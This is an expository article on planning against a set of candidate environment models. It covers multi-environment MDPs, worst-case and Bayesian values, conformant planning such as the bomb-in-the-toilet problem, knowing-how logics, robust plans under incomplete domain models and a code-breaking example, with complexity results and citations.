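# Robust planning against a set of candidate models

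## What it means for one plan to succeed in every candidate environment

Robust planning against a set of candidate models means choosing how to act when several descriptions of the world are plausible and the agent does not know which is true. A robot may have four possible maps of its maze, or a doctor two models of how patients respond to a drug. A candidate environment is one such description, complete enough to give the consequences of every action. The agent can look for a single plan that succeeds in every environment its observations have not ruled out, or it can assign each environment a probability and look for the plan that does best on average. Researchers in automated planning, formal verification, operations research and machine learning work on both approaches, often without a common vocabulary. *An Introduction to Multi-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin, 2026)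 lists three names under which different fields arrived at essentially the same mathematical object.

### Two levers

The smallest interesting example has two levers, a and b, and the agent may pull one of them once. In environment 1, lever a wins and lever b loses, and in environment 2 the reverse is true. The agent cannot tell the two environments apart before it pulls a lever.

Each environment has a simple winning plan, but no single plan wins in both, because "pull a" is certain to lose in environment 2 and "pull b" is certain to lose in environment 1.

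An agent can improve its guaranteed chance of winning by choosing at random. If it pulls *a* with probability *p*, it wins with probability *p* in environment 1 and 1 − *p* in environment 2. Its guaranteed chance is the smaller of the two, which is largest at *p* = 1/2. Tossing a fair coin therefore guarantees a one-in-two chance of winning in either environment, whereas any plan that doesn't randomise has no chance of winning in one of them. Raskin and Sankur (2018) use this example in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* to show that an agent may have to randomise.

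Now suppose that before pulling, the agent sees a lamp that shines red in environment 1 and green in environment 2. The plan "pull a on red, pull b on green" is certain to win in both. This is still one plan, because the agent can write it down in advance without knowing which environment it is in. Its actions differ between the environments only because the observations differ.

The example turns on the order of two quantifiers:

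- For each environment there is some policy that succeeds in it. (∀i ∃σ)
- There is one policy that succeeds in all environments. (∃σ ∀i)

Here i stands for an environment and σ for a policy, the rule that fixes what the agent does. The second statement implies the first, but the blind levers example shows that the first does not imply the second. This difference depends on σ not having access to i. If a policy could observe the true environment directly, the agent could follow the winning plan for that environment, and the two statements would be equivalent.

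Logicians have studied the same gap as a question about knowledge. In *Strategically Knowing How*, Fervari, Herzig and colleagues (2017) describe a doctor who wants to cure a patient's pain but does not know whether the patient has an allergy. Pills work if there is no allergy, in which case surgery is not an option, but if there is one, pills may do nothing and surgery is sure to work. A doctor who can test for the allergy knows how to cure the patient, by testing first and then choosing the treatment. A doctor who cannot test knows that a cure exists but cannot name a treatment that is sure to work. Philosophers call the first kind of knowledge *de re* and the second *de dicto*, and Fervari and colleagues use "knowing how" only for the first.

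### Models, histories and policies

The standard model of a single environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, a starting state s₀ and a transition function δ, where δ(s, a)(s′) is the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. In a two-state example from the textbook chapter *Decision Processes*, Sam is either healthy or sick and spends each weekend either partying or relaxing. When healthy, Sam stays healthy with probability 0.7 after partying and 0.95 after relaxing.

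A history is the record of states and actions so far, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, and so on, up to the current state. A policy (usually called a "strategy" in papers on verification) gives the next action, or the probability of each action, for every possible history. A fixed sequence of actions is a policy that ignores what the agent observes. In a single known MDP, for the usual goals, some best policy looks only at the current state. With several candidates, the current state is no longer enough, because the history is evidence about which candidate is true.

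An objective is the set of infinite runs that count as success. A reachability objective contains the runs that visit a target state at least once, and a safety objective contains the runs that never leave a safe set. Many of the theorems concern parity objectives, a broader family that includes both. In a parity objective, each state has a number, and a run succeeds if the largest number that occurs infinitely often is even.

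A multi-environment MDP, or MEMDP, has one set of states, one set of actions and a finite collection of transition functions δᵢ, one for each environment i in an index set I. One environment is the true one throughout the run. The agent sees the current state at every step but is not told which environment it is in. Raskin and Sankur introduced the model in 2014 and motivate it with a course of treatment that has to work for two populations of patients whom doctors cannot tell apart by diagnosis. The therapy may respond to how the patient reacts, but it has to be the same therapy for everyone. They also want a single policy because designing several can cost too much.

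Suppose a friend thinks Sam's chance of staying healthy after a party is 0.4, not 0.7. Sam's weekends then become an MEMDP with two models, which share their states and actions and differ in one transition probability. The problem now has two kinds of uncertainty. Whether Sam falls ill is a matter of chance within a model, decided again each weekend. Which model is true is unknown but stays the same every weekend, so Sam can learn it. Someone who plans for the worst case still averages over the first kind of uncertainty and assumes the worst only about the second.

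In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent sees only an observation, which several states can share, and its policy can depend only on the actions and observations so far. An MEMDP with probabilities on its environments is a POMDP whose full state is the pair (s, i), where the agent observes s but not i. The hidden part i never changes. In a general POMDP, the hidden part can change at every step, so an agent that has identified the current state may become uncertain about the state again later.

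### What a history rules out

Some observations are impossible in some environments, and those observations eliminate candidates. The consistent set K contains the environments that give the history so far a probability above zero. At the start K is the whole of I. When the agent takes action a in state s and sees the next state s′, the update is

K′ = { i in K : δᵢ(s, a)(s′) > 0 }.

With the free look at the lamp, K starts as {1, 2}, and seeing red reduces it to {1}. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges, 2023) gives a slightly larger example with three environments, where the agent can ask two questions before guessing which environment it is in. In environment 1, both replies are "switch". In environment 2, the first is "stay" and the second is "switch". In environment 3, both are "stay". If the first reply is "switch", K shrinks to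 {1} and the agent can guess. If the first reply is "stay", K becomes {2, 3}, and the second question determines which of the two environments the agent is in.

The consistent set K can only shrink, because an environment that gives an observed step probability zero is ruled out permanently. With n candidates, K can therefore change at most n − 1 times if the true environment is among them. Van der Vegt and colleagues build their method on this property. They show that an agent trying to reach a target with probability 1 in every environment needs to remember only the current state and K. In principle, this greatly reduces what the agent must remember, but the number of possible sets K doubles with each added candidate, so twenty environments have 1,048,576 subsets.

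The set K records only which environments are still possible. If the agent observes a step that has probability 0.9 in one environment and 0.001 in another, both stay in K, even though the step strongly favors the first. To use this evidence, the agent has to keep a belief, which assigns a probability to each environment, and update it by Bayes' rule.

### Grades of success

"Succeeds in every environment" can mean several things, and they come apart even with the levers. From the strongest demand to the weakest:

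1. *Success on every run.* No sequence of events that is possible under the policy, in any environment, ends in failure.
2. *Almost-sure success.* One policy succeeds with probability 1 in every environment. Failing runs may exist, but together they have probability zero.
3. *Limit-sure success.* For every ε above zero, some policy succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε in every environment. The policy may have to change as ε shrinks, and perhaps none reaches probability 1.
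4. *Success above a threshold.* One policy succeeds with probability at least λ in every environment, for some λ such as 0.5 or 0.9.

Changing the lamp gives the lever problem each of these grades in turn. In every row, the agent may press a button to consult the lamp as often as it likes before pulling a lever, and it loses if it never pulls one.

| The lamp | What the agent should do | Strongest demand it can meet |
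|---|---|---|
| Red in environment 1, green in environment 2 | Press once and follow the colour | Success on every run |
| The same colours, but dark on half of all presses | Press until the lamp lights, then follow the colour | Almost-sure success |
| Red on 2/3 of presses in environment 1 and on 1/3 in environment 2, otherwise green | Press many times and follow the majority | Limit-sure success |
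| No lamp | Toss a coin | Success with probability 1/2 |

With the lamp that is sometimes dark, the agent could keep pressing forever, see a dark lamp every time, and never pull a lever. The probability that every press so far has been dark is 1/2 after one press and 1/4 after two, and it approaches zero as the presses continue.

In the lamp with the 2/3 and 1/3 frequencies, which follows an example in Raskin's survey, either colour can appear in either environment, so K never shrinks. Any history that leads the agent to pull has positive probability in both environments, and the pull is wrong in one of them, so the agent cannot succeed with probability 1 in both. But it can get as close as it likes by pressing more times before it pulls. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an observed frequency strays from the true one, the chance of a misleading majority after n presses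 is at most 2·exp(−n/18). For 99% reliability 96 presses are enough, and for one error in a million, 262. Raskin and Sankur give the general rate for two environments: the memory that suffices grows with the logarithm of 1/ε and with 1/η², where η is the smallest nonzero difference between the environments' probabilities. Halving η therefore roughly quadruples that memory.

In a single MDP, almost-sure and limit-sure success coincide because an optimal policy always exists. They can differ in an MEMDP because the planner does not know which model is the true one. For safety objectives, almost-sure success is equivalent to success on every run, even in an MEMDP, because a run that leaves the safe set does so after finitely many steps, and every possible finite history has positive probability.

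Randomising matters only for thresholds below 1. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* that an agent aiming at almost-sure or limit-sure success never needs to randomise. Thresholds below 1 can also require unbounded memory. Suppose that each press of the button carries some risk of ending the observation period and forcing the agent to choose. The best policy then compares the evidence for the two environments when the agent has to choose. Since that moment can come arbitrarily late, no fixed amount of memory is always enough to store the tally of evidence.

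### Worst-case value and prior value

Write Pᵢ(success) for the probability that a policy σ meets the objective when environment i is true. The worst-case value is the best guarantee that one policy can give:

worst-case value = max over σ of ( min over i of Pᵢ(success) ).

The prior value needs one more ingredient, a prior b that assigns each environment a weight b(i), with the weights adding up to 1:

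prior value = max over σ of ( sum over i of b(i) · Pᵢ(success) ).

Strictly, both maxima should be suprema, since policies may approach a value of 1 without ever attaining it, as with the third lamp. *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) uses suprema.

For the blind levers, let q be the prior weight on environment 1. The agent does best on average by pulling the lever that is more likely to win, so the prior value is the larger of q and 1 − q. This is 0.9 when q is 0.9, and it reaches its minimum of 1/2, the worst-case value, when q is 1/2. Bordais and Raskin prove that for parity objectives the worst-case value always equals the lowest prior value (strictly, the infimum) over all possible priors. A Bayesian planner with the least favorable prior therefore gets the same value as a cautious planner, but not necessarily a cautious policy. At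 q = 1/2, "always pull a" scores 1/2 on average, as the coin does, but loses every time in environment 2.

The two treatments agree when the agent can succeed with probability 1, or as near to 1 as it likes, provided that the prior gives every environment some weight. Bordais and Raskin argue that as a policy's average probability of failure approaches zero, so does its probability of failure in each environment. For example, if the least likely environment has weight 0.01 and a policy fails on average with probability 0.0001, then it fails in that environment with probability at most 0.0001/0.01, or 1%, even if all of the failure falls there. So a planner who only cares about near-certain success doesn't need to settle which of these priors is right. At lower probabilities of success the choice of prior matters, and a Bayesian may rationally give up on an unlikely environment altogether.

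This also clears up a disagreement in the literature. Van der Vegt and colleagues describe MEMDPs as a subclass of POMDPs, while Chatterjee and colleagues say they are not. Van der Vegt and colleagues recast a MEMDP as a POMDP by giving every environment the same weight. This is harmless for almost-sure success, the only objective they study, but it fails for thresholds, because an agent in a POMDP never needs to randomise, whereas an agent with two blind levers and a worst-case objective does. Raskin therefore treats the worst-case problem as a game against an opponent whose only move is to choose the environment, hidden from the agent, at the start.

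Scoring a plan only as a success or a failure is crude for many purposes. The textbook chapter *Planning with Uncertainty* points out that an agent bent on minimising its chance of injury in a car accident would never get into a car, or even walk on a pavement. Both formulas work equally well with expected reward in place of Pᵢ(success). *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2025) uses the worst-case formula this way for candidates that are POMDPs, and warns that the reward functions must then share a scale. If two experts measure reward in different units, the choice of units can determine which environment counts as the worst.

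### How hard it is to find out

Whether a single policy can meet a given requirement in every environment is a yes-or-no question, and computer scientists classify such questions by the resources a computer needs to answer them.

- P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input.
- NP is the class in which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, even if finding one may take far longer; the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* compares it to a jigsaw, which is slow to assemble and easy to inspect.
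- PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, however long it takes.
- A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers every instance of it correctly.

A problem is "hard" for a class if every problem in the class translates into it efficiently, and "complete" if it also belongs to the class. Whether P and NP differ was still an open question on 28 November 2026 (The News International, *AI and P vs NP problem*, 2026). Calling a problem NP-hard therefore means that nobody knows a fast general method for it, which is weaker than a proof that none exists.

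The results below are for the models above with a reachability objective. EXPTIME and EXPSPACE are the classes of problems that can be solved in exponential time and with exponential memory, respectively.

| Question | One MDP | MEMDP, worst case | POMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is almost-sure success possible? | In P | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Is limit-sure success possible? | In P | PSPACE-complete | Undecidable |
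| Is the value above a threshold, give or take ε? | In P | In EXPSPACE, and NP-hard | Undecidable |

Raskin's introduction lists almost-sure reachability in POMDPs as undecidable. That looks like a mistake, since both Chatterjee and colleagues and van der Vegt and colleagues report it as EXPTIME-complete. The complexities in the MEMDP column are lower because the hidden environment never changes. Since K can only shrink, an algorithm can solve the problem for smaller sets first and then for larger ones, reusing memory. If the number of environments is a fixed constant, the first two questions are in P. The third remains NP-hard even with two environments, and no one knows whether an algorithm can decide the exact value, without the margin ε.

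### The list itself

All of these guarantees assume that the true environment is on the list, which no theorem about the list can prove. Raskin explicitly assumes that the true transition function is one of finitely many candidates. When this assumption fails, the minimum over i is no guarantee for the agent's actual environment, and K may end up empty or, less conspicuously, contain only a false candidate that happens to fit.

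Adding environments to the list is the obvious precaution, but it can lower the worst-case value and never raise it. With environment 1 alone, the lever problem has value 1. Adding environment 2 lowers it to 1/2. If an environment 3 is added in which both levers lose, the value is 0 for every policy, so the worst-case rule no longer prefers the coin to any other policy. A Bayesian who gives environment 3 a weight of 0.01 loses at most 0.01 from the average and still chooses between the levers as before.

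## The bomb in the toilet: plans made without any observations

An agent has a toilet and two packages, one of which contains an armed bomb. Dunking the package that contains the bomb disarms it, and dunking the other package does nothing. The agent cannot find out which package is which, but dunking both is certain to disarm the bomb. Pryor and Collins (1996), in *Planning for Contingencies*, credit the puzzle to Moore, citing a 1987 paper by McDermott. The puzzle has since become a standard test for planning programs.

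As with the blind levers, there are two candidate environments and the agent sees nothing that distinguishes them. No fixed plan works in both lever environments because the agent has only one pull. In the bomb problem, it has time to do what each environment requires, one after the other. According to Pryor and Collins, this works if the actions for one case do not interfere with those for the other and the agent can carry them all out in either case.

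Conformant planning searches for plans of this kind, which are fixed sequences of actions that reach the goal from every possible initial state, whatever the uncertain effects of the actions. In the terms of the previous section, a conformant plan succeeds on every run. It also needs no probabilities. A probabilistic planner would have to assume odds for where the bomb is, but "dunk both" works for any odds. *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti and Roveri, 2000) gives a more realistic example, a microprocessor at power-up, whose internal state is unknown and unobservable.

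### Adding a clogged toilet

Suppose now that every dunk clogs the toilet, that the agent cannot dunk anything in a clogged toilet, and that flushing clears it. The plan becomes dunk, flush, dunk. Bryce, Kambhampati and Smith (2006), in *Planning Graph Heuristics for Belief Space Search*, trace what is possible after each step:

| After | If the bomb is in package 1 | If the bomb is in package 2 |
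|---|---|---|
| Start | armed, toilet clear | armed, toilet clear |
| Dunk package 1 | disarmed, clogged | armed, clogged |
| Flush | disarmed, clear | armed, clear |
| Dunk package 2 | disarmed, clogged | disarmed, clogged |

Each row is a set of possible states. Every set has two members, so the agent never learns where the bomb was. The plan works because the bomb is disarmed in both members of the last set.

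In Cimatti and Roveri's version, the toilet may be clogged at the start, each dunk may clog it, and the agent must finish with a disarmed bomb and a clear toilet. Their plan is flush, dunk, flush, dunk, flush.

| After | Possible states | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Start | armed, in package 1 or 2; toilet clear or clogged | 4 |
| Flush | armed, in package 1 or 2; clear | 2 |
| Dunk package 1 | disarmed in 1 or armed in 2; clear or clogged | 4 |
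| Flush | disarmed in 1 or armed in 2; clear | 2 |
| Dunk package 2 | disarmed, in package 1 or 2; clear or clogged | 4 |
| Flush | disarmed, in package 1 or 2; clear | 2 |

Each flush halves the set of states the agent could be in now, even though the agent sees nothing, because the toilet ends up clear whether or not it was clogged before. Unlike the consistent set K, this set can also grow, as it does after each dunk. K keeps all four starting states here, since no observation ever contradicts any of them.

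Actions can remove all uncertainty about the current state. *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (Palacios and Geffner, 2009) uses a test problem in which an agent must reach the centre of an empty square grid without knowing where it starts. Moves against the edge have no effect. On an 8 × 8 grid, the agent could start in any of 64 positions. Seven moves to the left leave 8 possible positions, seven moves down leave only one corner, and the agent can then walk to the centre. Robots can use physical contact in the same way. *Motion Generation With Environmental Constraints* (2026) describes planning with "manipulation funnels", which are contacts with the surroundings that reduce uncertainty about the state.

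### Searching over sets of states

Let P be a planning problem whose actions have deterministic effects, and let P/s be the ordinary, or "classical", planning problem that results from fixing the initial state to s. An action sequence π is a conformant plan for P if it is a classical plan for P/s for every possible initial state s. This is the ∃∀ pattern of the previous section, with initial states in place of environments.

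When effects are uncertain, the definition has to follow the whole set of possible states. If B is the current set, then after action a it becomes

B′ = { s′ : a can lead from some s in B to s′ }.

The plan is conformant if each action is possible in every state of the set at that point and the final set contains only goal states. The first condition excludes plans that try an action in the hope that it will be possible. Cimatti and Roveri call such plans "reckless" and give the example of starting to repair an electrical device without being sure that the power is off.

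Planning is now a path-finding problem in which each node is a set of states and each action leads from one set to another. The difficulty is the number of nodes, since even the eight states of the bomb problem have 255 non-empty subsets.

Cimatti and Roveri search backwards from the goal. For a given set and action, their algorithm finds all the states in which the action is possible and is certain to lead into the set. In the bomb problem this goes as follows:

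1. The goal is a disarmed bomb and a clear toilet.
2. A flush is certain to achieve this from any state with a disarmed bomb. A dunk never is, because it may clog the toilet.
3. Dunking package 1 is certain to lead to a disarmed bomb if the toilet is clear and the bomb is either in package 1 or already disarmed.
4. With a flush before that, the toilet no longer has to be clear.
5. With a dunk of package 2 before that, the location of the bomb no longer matters, but the toilet has to be clear.
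6. With one more flush at the beginning, the plan works from all eight states.

The last set contains all four initial states, so the search is over. Because the algorithm considers plans in order of length, the first conformant plan it finds is as short as possible. If a round of the search produces no new sets, no such plan exists.

The method is "symbolic" because the program stores a set of states as a logical formula instead of a list. It represents each formula as a binary decision diagram, a graph of yes-or-no tests that engineers use to verify circuits. The set of four initial states is "not disarmed", which takes one test, while the goal set of two states takes two. A very large set can have a small diagram, but some formulas need an exponentially large one whatever the order of the tests.

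In the version where every dunk clogs the toilet, the program found the 19-step plan for ten packages in 0.7 seconds on a 300 MHz computer. CGP, an earlier planner that builds a separate graph for each possible world, took 158 seconds. Without clogging, CGP was faster because it can dunk all the packages in a single parallel step. Decision diagrams reduce the memory needed to store each set, but the search may still visit very many sets. Cimatti and Roveri's program stored 2,046 sets for ten packages and 131,070 for sixteen. The number doubled with each added package, and the sixteen-package problem took 99 seconds.

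### Translating the problem into a classical one

Palacios and Geffner avoid searching over sets by rewriting the conformant problem as a classical one, which they give to an off-the-shelf planner. Their method assumes that actions have deterministic effects, so all the uncertainty is in the initial state, though they also describe an extension to uncertain effects.

The translation attaches a tag to each fact. The tagged fact KL/t means "if t was true at the start, then L is certainly true now". In the simple bomb problem, dunking package 1 makes "disarmed, if the bomb started in 1" true, and dunking package 2 makes "disarmed, if the bomb started in 2" true. The bomb must have started in one of the two packages, so a "merge" action can combine these facts into plain "disarmed". Merges represent reasoning by cases, and the program deletes them from the finished plan.

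The tags matter more when the cases interfere. In another of their examples, an object is at location 1 or location 2, and a gripper has to take it to location 3. If the gripper tries to pick up something from an empty location, nothing happens when the gripper is empty, but if it is already holding the object, it drops the object there.

| After | If the object started at 1 | If the object started at 2 |
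|---|---|---|
| Start | at 1 | at 2 |
| Pick up at 1 | in the gripper | at 2 |
| Drop at 3 | at 3 | at 2 |
| Pick up at 2 | at 3 | in the gripper |
| Drop at 3 | at 3 | at 3 |

A merge then gives "at 3" without a tag. The first drop is needed because without it an object from location 1 would end up at location 2. The translation accounts for this with "cancellation" rules. If an action might undo a fact under some tag, the fact stops being certain under that tag.

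Every plan the classical planner finds this way is a valid conformant plan, provided that each merge covers all the cases. Whether the planner can find every conformant plan depends on the choice of tags. With no tags, it misses "dunk both", since neither dunk alone makes it certain that the bomb is disarmed. Using one tag for each possible initial state lets it find every conformant plan, but the number of tags can become too large. A bomb problem with 20 packages had about a million initial states in the encoding used, and this version of the translation ran out of memory.

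Often a few tags are enough. Suppose that at least one of n keys opens a lock and the agent can try each of them. There are 2ⁿ − 1 possible sets of working keys, or 1,048,575 for twenty keys. But a plan that succeeds whenever exactly one key works also succeeds when several do, because extra working keys don't make it fail. The agent therefore needs to consider only twenty "critical" initial states, one for each key.

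Palacios and Geffner use a problem's conformant width to measure how large such savings can be. For each goal and each precondition of an action, they collect the uncertain statements about the initial state that are relevant to it. The width is the largest number of these statements that the planner has to split into cases jointly for any one goal or precondition. The computation needed for a complete translation grows exponentially with the width but only polynomially with the rest of the problem. The bomb problem has width 1 however many packages there are. Of the fifteen families of test problems whose width they list, ten have width 1. The exceptions are problems whose unknowns all affect one another. For example, if a robot with room for one object has to collect m objects from unknown places, the width can be m, because whether its hand is empty depends on where all of them were.

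Their planner, T0, won the conformant track of the 2006 International Planning Competition. In their own tests, it solved a bomb problem with 100 packages and one toilet in half a second, while Conformant-FF, which searches over sets of states and is built on a related classical planner, took 57 seconds. But the translation did worse on some other problems. KACMBP, a planner that uses decision diagrams, took 0.3 seconds to find the centre of a 100 × 100 grid, on which T0 ran out of memory. KACMBP also solved larger sorting-network problems than T0 could. The width of these problems equals the number of inputs.

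In the 2008 competition, T0 lost to a planner called CPA(H), which searches over sets of states. The gap was widest in a family of 90 problems about collecting objects from unknown places, where CPA(H) solved 76 and T0 solved 20. Palacios and Geffner found a bug that had kept T0 from detecting that these problems have width 1. With the bug fixed, T0 solved 60. T0's plans were also much shorter than CPA(H)'s, with 470 actions against 2,881 in one case.

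### Why even checking a plan is hard

A computer can check a classical plan by simulating it once. A conformant plan has to work from every initial state, and n unknown yes-or-no facts allow up to 2ⁿ of them. One initial state from which a plan fails is enough to prove it bad, but nobody knows a comparably short proof that works for every good plan, so conformant plans, unlike the jigsaw in the previous section, are not easy to check. Checking becomes easy again when the width is small, because simulating the plan from the critical initial states is enough.

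*Thirty years of Epistemic Specifications* (2021) reports that finding a conformant plan of polynomially bounded length is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The class Σ₂ᵖ contains questions of the form "is there an x such that, for all y, a quick test succeeds?", and computer scientists generally expect it to be larger than NP. Without a limit on length, the problem is EXPSPACE-complete in the number of variables that describe a state. *A Dynamic Epistemic Framework for Conformant Planning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2016) shows that the problem is in PSPACE if the input lists every state explicitly. The two results are compatible because n variables can describe 2ⁿ states, so the explicit list of states is exponentially longer than the list of variables.

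### Knowing how

Logicians have used conformant plans to define what it means to know how to do something. Yu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a spy in a hotel who has to reach a safe place but has lost track of where they are:

| Place | Moving right leads to | Moving up leads to |
|---|---|---|
| s₂ (possible start) | s₃ | s₆ |
| s₃ (possible start) | s₄ (safe) | s₇ (safe) |
| s₄ (safe) | s₅ | s₈ (safe) |

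Moving up or moving right once fails from s₂, and moving right twice overshoots from s₃. Moving right and then up works from both, because it takes the set of possible states from {s₂, s₃} to {s₃, s₄} to {s₇, s₈}. A spy who started at s₃ is safe after the first move but doesn't know it, and the logic can express this difference.

*A Logic of Knowing How* (Wang, 2015) uses the formula Kh(ψ, φ) to mean "the agent knows how to achieve φ given ψ". The formula is true if there is a single sequence of actions that the agent can carry out in full from every state where ψ holds, and that always ends in a state where φ holds. Someone who happens to buy the winning ticket does not know how to win the lottery, because they could not have guaranteed the result. The condition ψ covers cases like a chef who has run out of sugar but still knows how to bake a cake given the ingredients.

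Under this definition, an agent that knows how to get from p to r and from r to q also knows how to get from p to q, because it can carry out one plan after the other. But an agent that knows how to achieve each of two goals may not know how to achieve both. For example, a cook with one egg may know how to boil it and how to fry it without knowing how to do both.

Wang's definition quantifies over all the states where ψ holds, regardless of which state the agent is in. Yu and colleagues instead track the set of states that the agent cannot tell apart and update it after every action. For a given starting point, the two definitions agree if ψ describes exactly that set. Both use fixed sequences of actions, which makes them stricter than the account by Fervari and colleagues in the previous section. The doctor who tests for an allergy and then chooses a treatment knows how to cure the patient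 on Fervari and colleagues' account but not on Wang's, because no fixed sequence of treatments works both with and without the allergy. In *Uncertainty-Based Semantics for Multi-Agent Knowing How Logics* (2021), Areces, Fervari and colleagues add that agents may also be unable to tell some plans apart.

### From all models to most models

So far the agent has had a correct description of what its actions can do. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do, 2013) considers planners whose description of the actions is incomplete. In its example, a robot with one gripper moves light and heavy balls between rooms. The person who wrote the model suspects that the gripper has a fault that would stop it from lifting heavy balls, and is unsure whether the gripper is clean. They can therefore mark "the ball is light" as a possible precondition of picking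 up a ball, and "the ball gets dirty" as a possible effect. Each marked condition or effect may or may not be real, so two of them give four candidate models, and K give 2ᴷ.

Suppose the robot has to move a heavy ball to the next room. No plan works in all four models, because in two of them the gripper cannot lift the ball. A conformant planner would report that there is no solution. Nguyen and colleagues instead score a plan by its robustness, the total probability of the models in which it succeeds:

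R(π) = sum of Pr(D) over all candidate models D in which π reaches the goal.

Each mark has a weight, which is the modeller's estimate of the probability that it is real. The default is 1/2, which gives the plan "pick up the ball, move, put it down" a robustness of 1/2. If the modeller estimates the fault's probability at only 0.1, robustness rises to 0.9. If the ball also has to stay clean, and the gripper has a 1/2 probability of being dirty, robustness falls to 0.45.

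Robustness is the average success rate under a prior, as in the previous section, applied to fixed action sequences. Since every weight lies strictly between 0 and 1, a robustness of 1 still means success in every model. With any lower threshold, the planner can ignore some models.

This lets a planner make a plan more reliable by adding actions. In one of their experiments, robots have to load heavy containers onto trucks, and each manufacturer's robots have a 0.7 probability of being unable to do it. Using robots from k manufacturers succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7ᵏ, which is 0.3 for one manufacturer and 0.83 for five. However many manufacturers there are, in one candidate model all of their robots fail, so a planner required to succeed in every model would never return a plan. With five manufacturers available, the planner found a plan of 48 actions for a threshold of 0.3 and one of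 66 actions for 0.4. The second plan was longer than necessary because it used robots from all five manufacturers, when two would have given a probability of 0.51.

Nguyen and colleagues find these plans by turning each mark into a hidden fact about the initial state, such as "the gripper is faulty", that no action can change. Uncertainty about the model then becomes uncertainty about the state, so a planner for probabilistic conformant planning can solve the problem.

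The drawback is that the result now depends on the weights. In another of their examples, a two-step plan succeeds in six of eight models and has robustness 0.75, but raising a single weight from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers this to 0.55. The authors also assume that the weights are independent of one another, because asking modellers for correlations would be too much work. Even computing the robustness of a given plan is hard. When the models are equally likely, it amounts to counting the ones in which the plan succeeds, and the problem is complete for #P, a class of counting problems at least as hard as those in NP.

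The method also drops Cimatti and Roveri's ban on reckless actions. If the robot tries an action whose preconditions are not met, nothing happens in the model and the plan continues. This assumption lets a second robot make up for the failure of the first, but it is wrong for the electrical device that may still be live.

The gripper either has the fault or does not, and if it does, the plan fails every time, so a robustness of 0.9 does not mean that the plan works nine times out of ten. Nguyen and colleagues contrast this with random effects, where trying again raises the chance of success. A robot that carries out a fixed sequence cannot respond to such a fault, even after the first attempt reveals it. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) describes a robot system that still plans blind, starting from the uncertain output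 of a vision-language model. However, the system monitors execution and replans when an action fails or when its observations no longer fit the belief behind the plan.

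## Breaking a code: observations that rule environments out for certain

Unlike a robot carrying out a conformant plan, an agent playing a code-breaking game relies on what it observes. The secret code is 00, 01, 10 or 11. The agent guesses a code, learns how many digits are correct and in the right position, and wins when that number is 2.

Each secret is an environment, and in each of them a given guess has only one possible reply. Every reply therefore rules out all the codes that would have produced a different one. Suppose the agent starts with 00, guesses 01 if the reply is 1, and guesses 11 if the reply is 0:

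| Secret | Reply to 00 | Consistent set K | Second guess and reply | Consistent set K | Guesses needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 2 | {00} | none | {00} | 1 |
| 01 | 1 | {01, 10} | 01, reply 2 | {01} | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | {01, 10} | 01, reply 0 | {10} | 3 |
| 11 | 0 | {11} | 11, reply 2 | {11} | 2 |

Three guesses are always enough, and by symmetry the agent could have started with any other code.

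### The same game with two guesses

With two guesses, no policy is certain to win. Whatever the agent guesses first, two of the four codes differ from it in exactly one digit. Both give the reply 1, so the agent has one guess left for two codes. The plan in the table loses when the secret is 10, because the agent has no guesses left by the time it has worked out the code.

Randomising helps, but it matters where the agent does it. If it always starts with 00 and tosses a coin after the reply 1, it wins with probability 1/2 against 01 and 10, so its guarantee is only 1/2. It does better by choosing the first guess uniformly at random. Against any given secret:

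- With probability 1/4, the first guess is right.
- With probability 1/4, both digits are wrong. The reply 0 then gives the secret away, and the second guess wins.
- With probability 1/2, one digit is wrong. The agent changes the first digit, say, and this is the wrong one half the time.

The total is 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/4, whatever the secret.

No policy can guarantee a success rate above 3/4. A policy that doesn't randomise wins against at most three of the four secrets, because the two codes that differ from its first guess in one digit lead to the same second guess, which can match only one of them. Its success rate, averaged over the four secrets with equal weights, is therefore at most 3/4. A policy that randomises is a mixture of such policies, so its average is also at most 3/4. Since the lowest of four numbers is never above their average, every policy has a success rate of 3/4 or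 less against at least one secret.

The proof uses a prior to answer a worst-case question. Under any prior, the agent does best on average by giving up on the least likely secret, so the prior value is 1 minus that secret's weight. This value is lowest when all four weights are 1/4, where it equals the worst-case value, as the theorem of Bordais and Raskin requires.

### Revealing transitions

A transition (s, a, s′) is revealing if it is possible in some of the candidate environments and impossible in others. Raskin and Sankur introduced the idea for two environments, where observing one such transition is enough to identify the true environment. With more candidates, it may only rule out some of them.

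Revealing transitions are just as conclusive when chance decides whether and when they occur. Chatterjee and colleagues give the example of a 52-card deck from which someone has removed a card. The agent may look at the top card and shuffle it back in as often as it likes, then has one chance to name the missing card. There are 52 environments, one for each card that could be missing, and each new card the agent sees eliminates one of them. The agent looks until it has seen 51 different cards, which takes about 230 looks on average, and names the remaining one. As with the lamp that is sometimes dark, an endless wait has probability zero, so the agent succeeds almost surely. If someone had instead added a duplicate card, any card could appear in any environment, and the agent could only estimate frequencies and get close to certainty.

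### Making the consistent set part of the state

The general method for a MEMDP replaces each state s by pairs (s, K), where K is the set of environments not yet ruled out. The agent always knows which pair it is in, and there are at most |S|·2^|I| pairs. The code game with three guesses needs seven states: the start, a win, a loss, and one for each combination of last reply (0 or 1) and guesses left (two or one). With sixteen subsets of the four codes, this gives 112 pairs, of which only 27 can occur. Far more pairs can occur with the deck, because any non-empty set of cards can be the set not yet seen, and there are about 4.5 quadrillion such sets.

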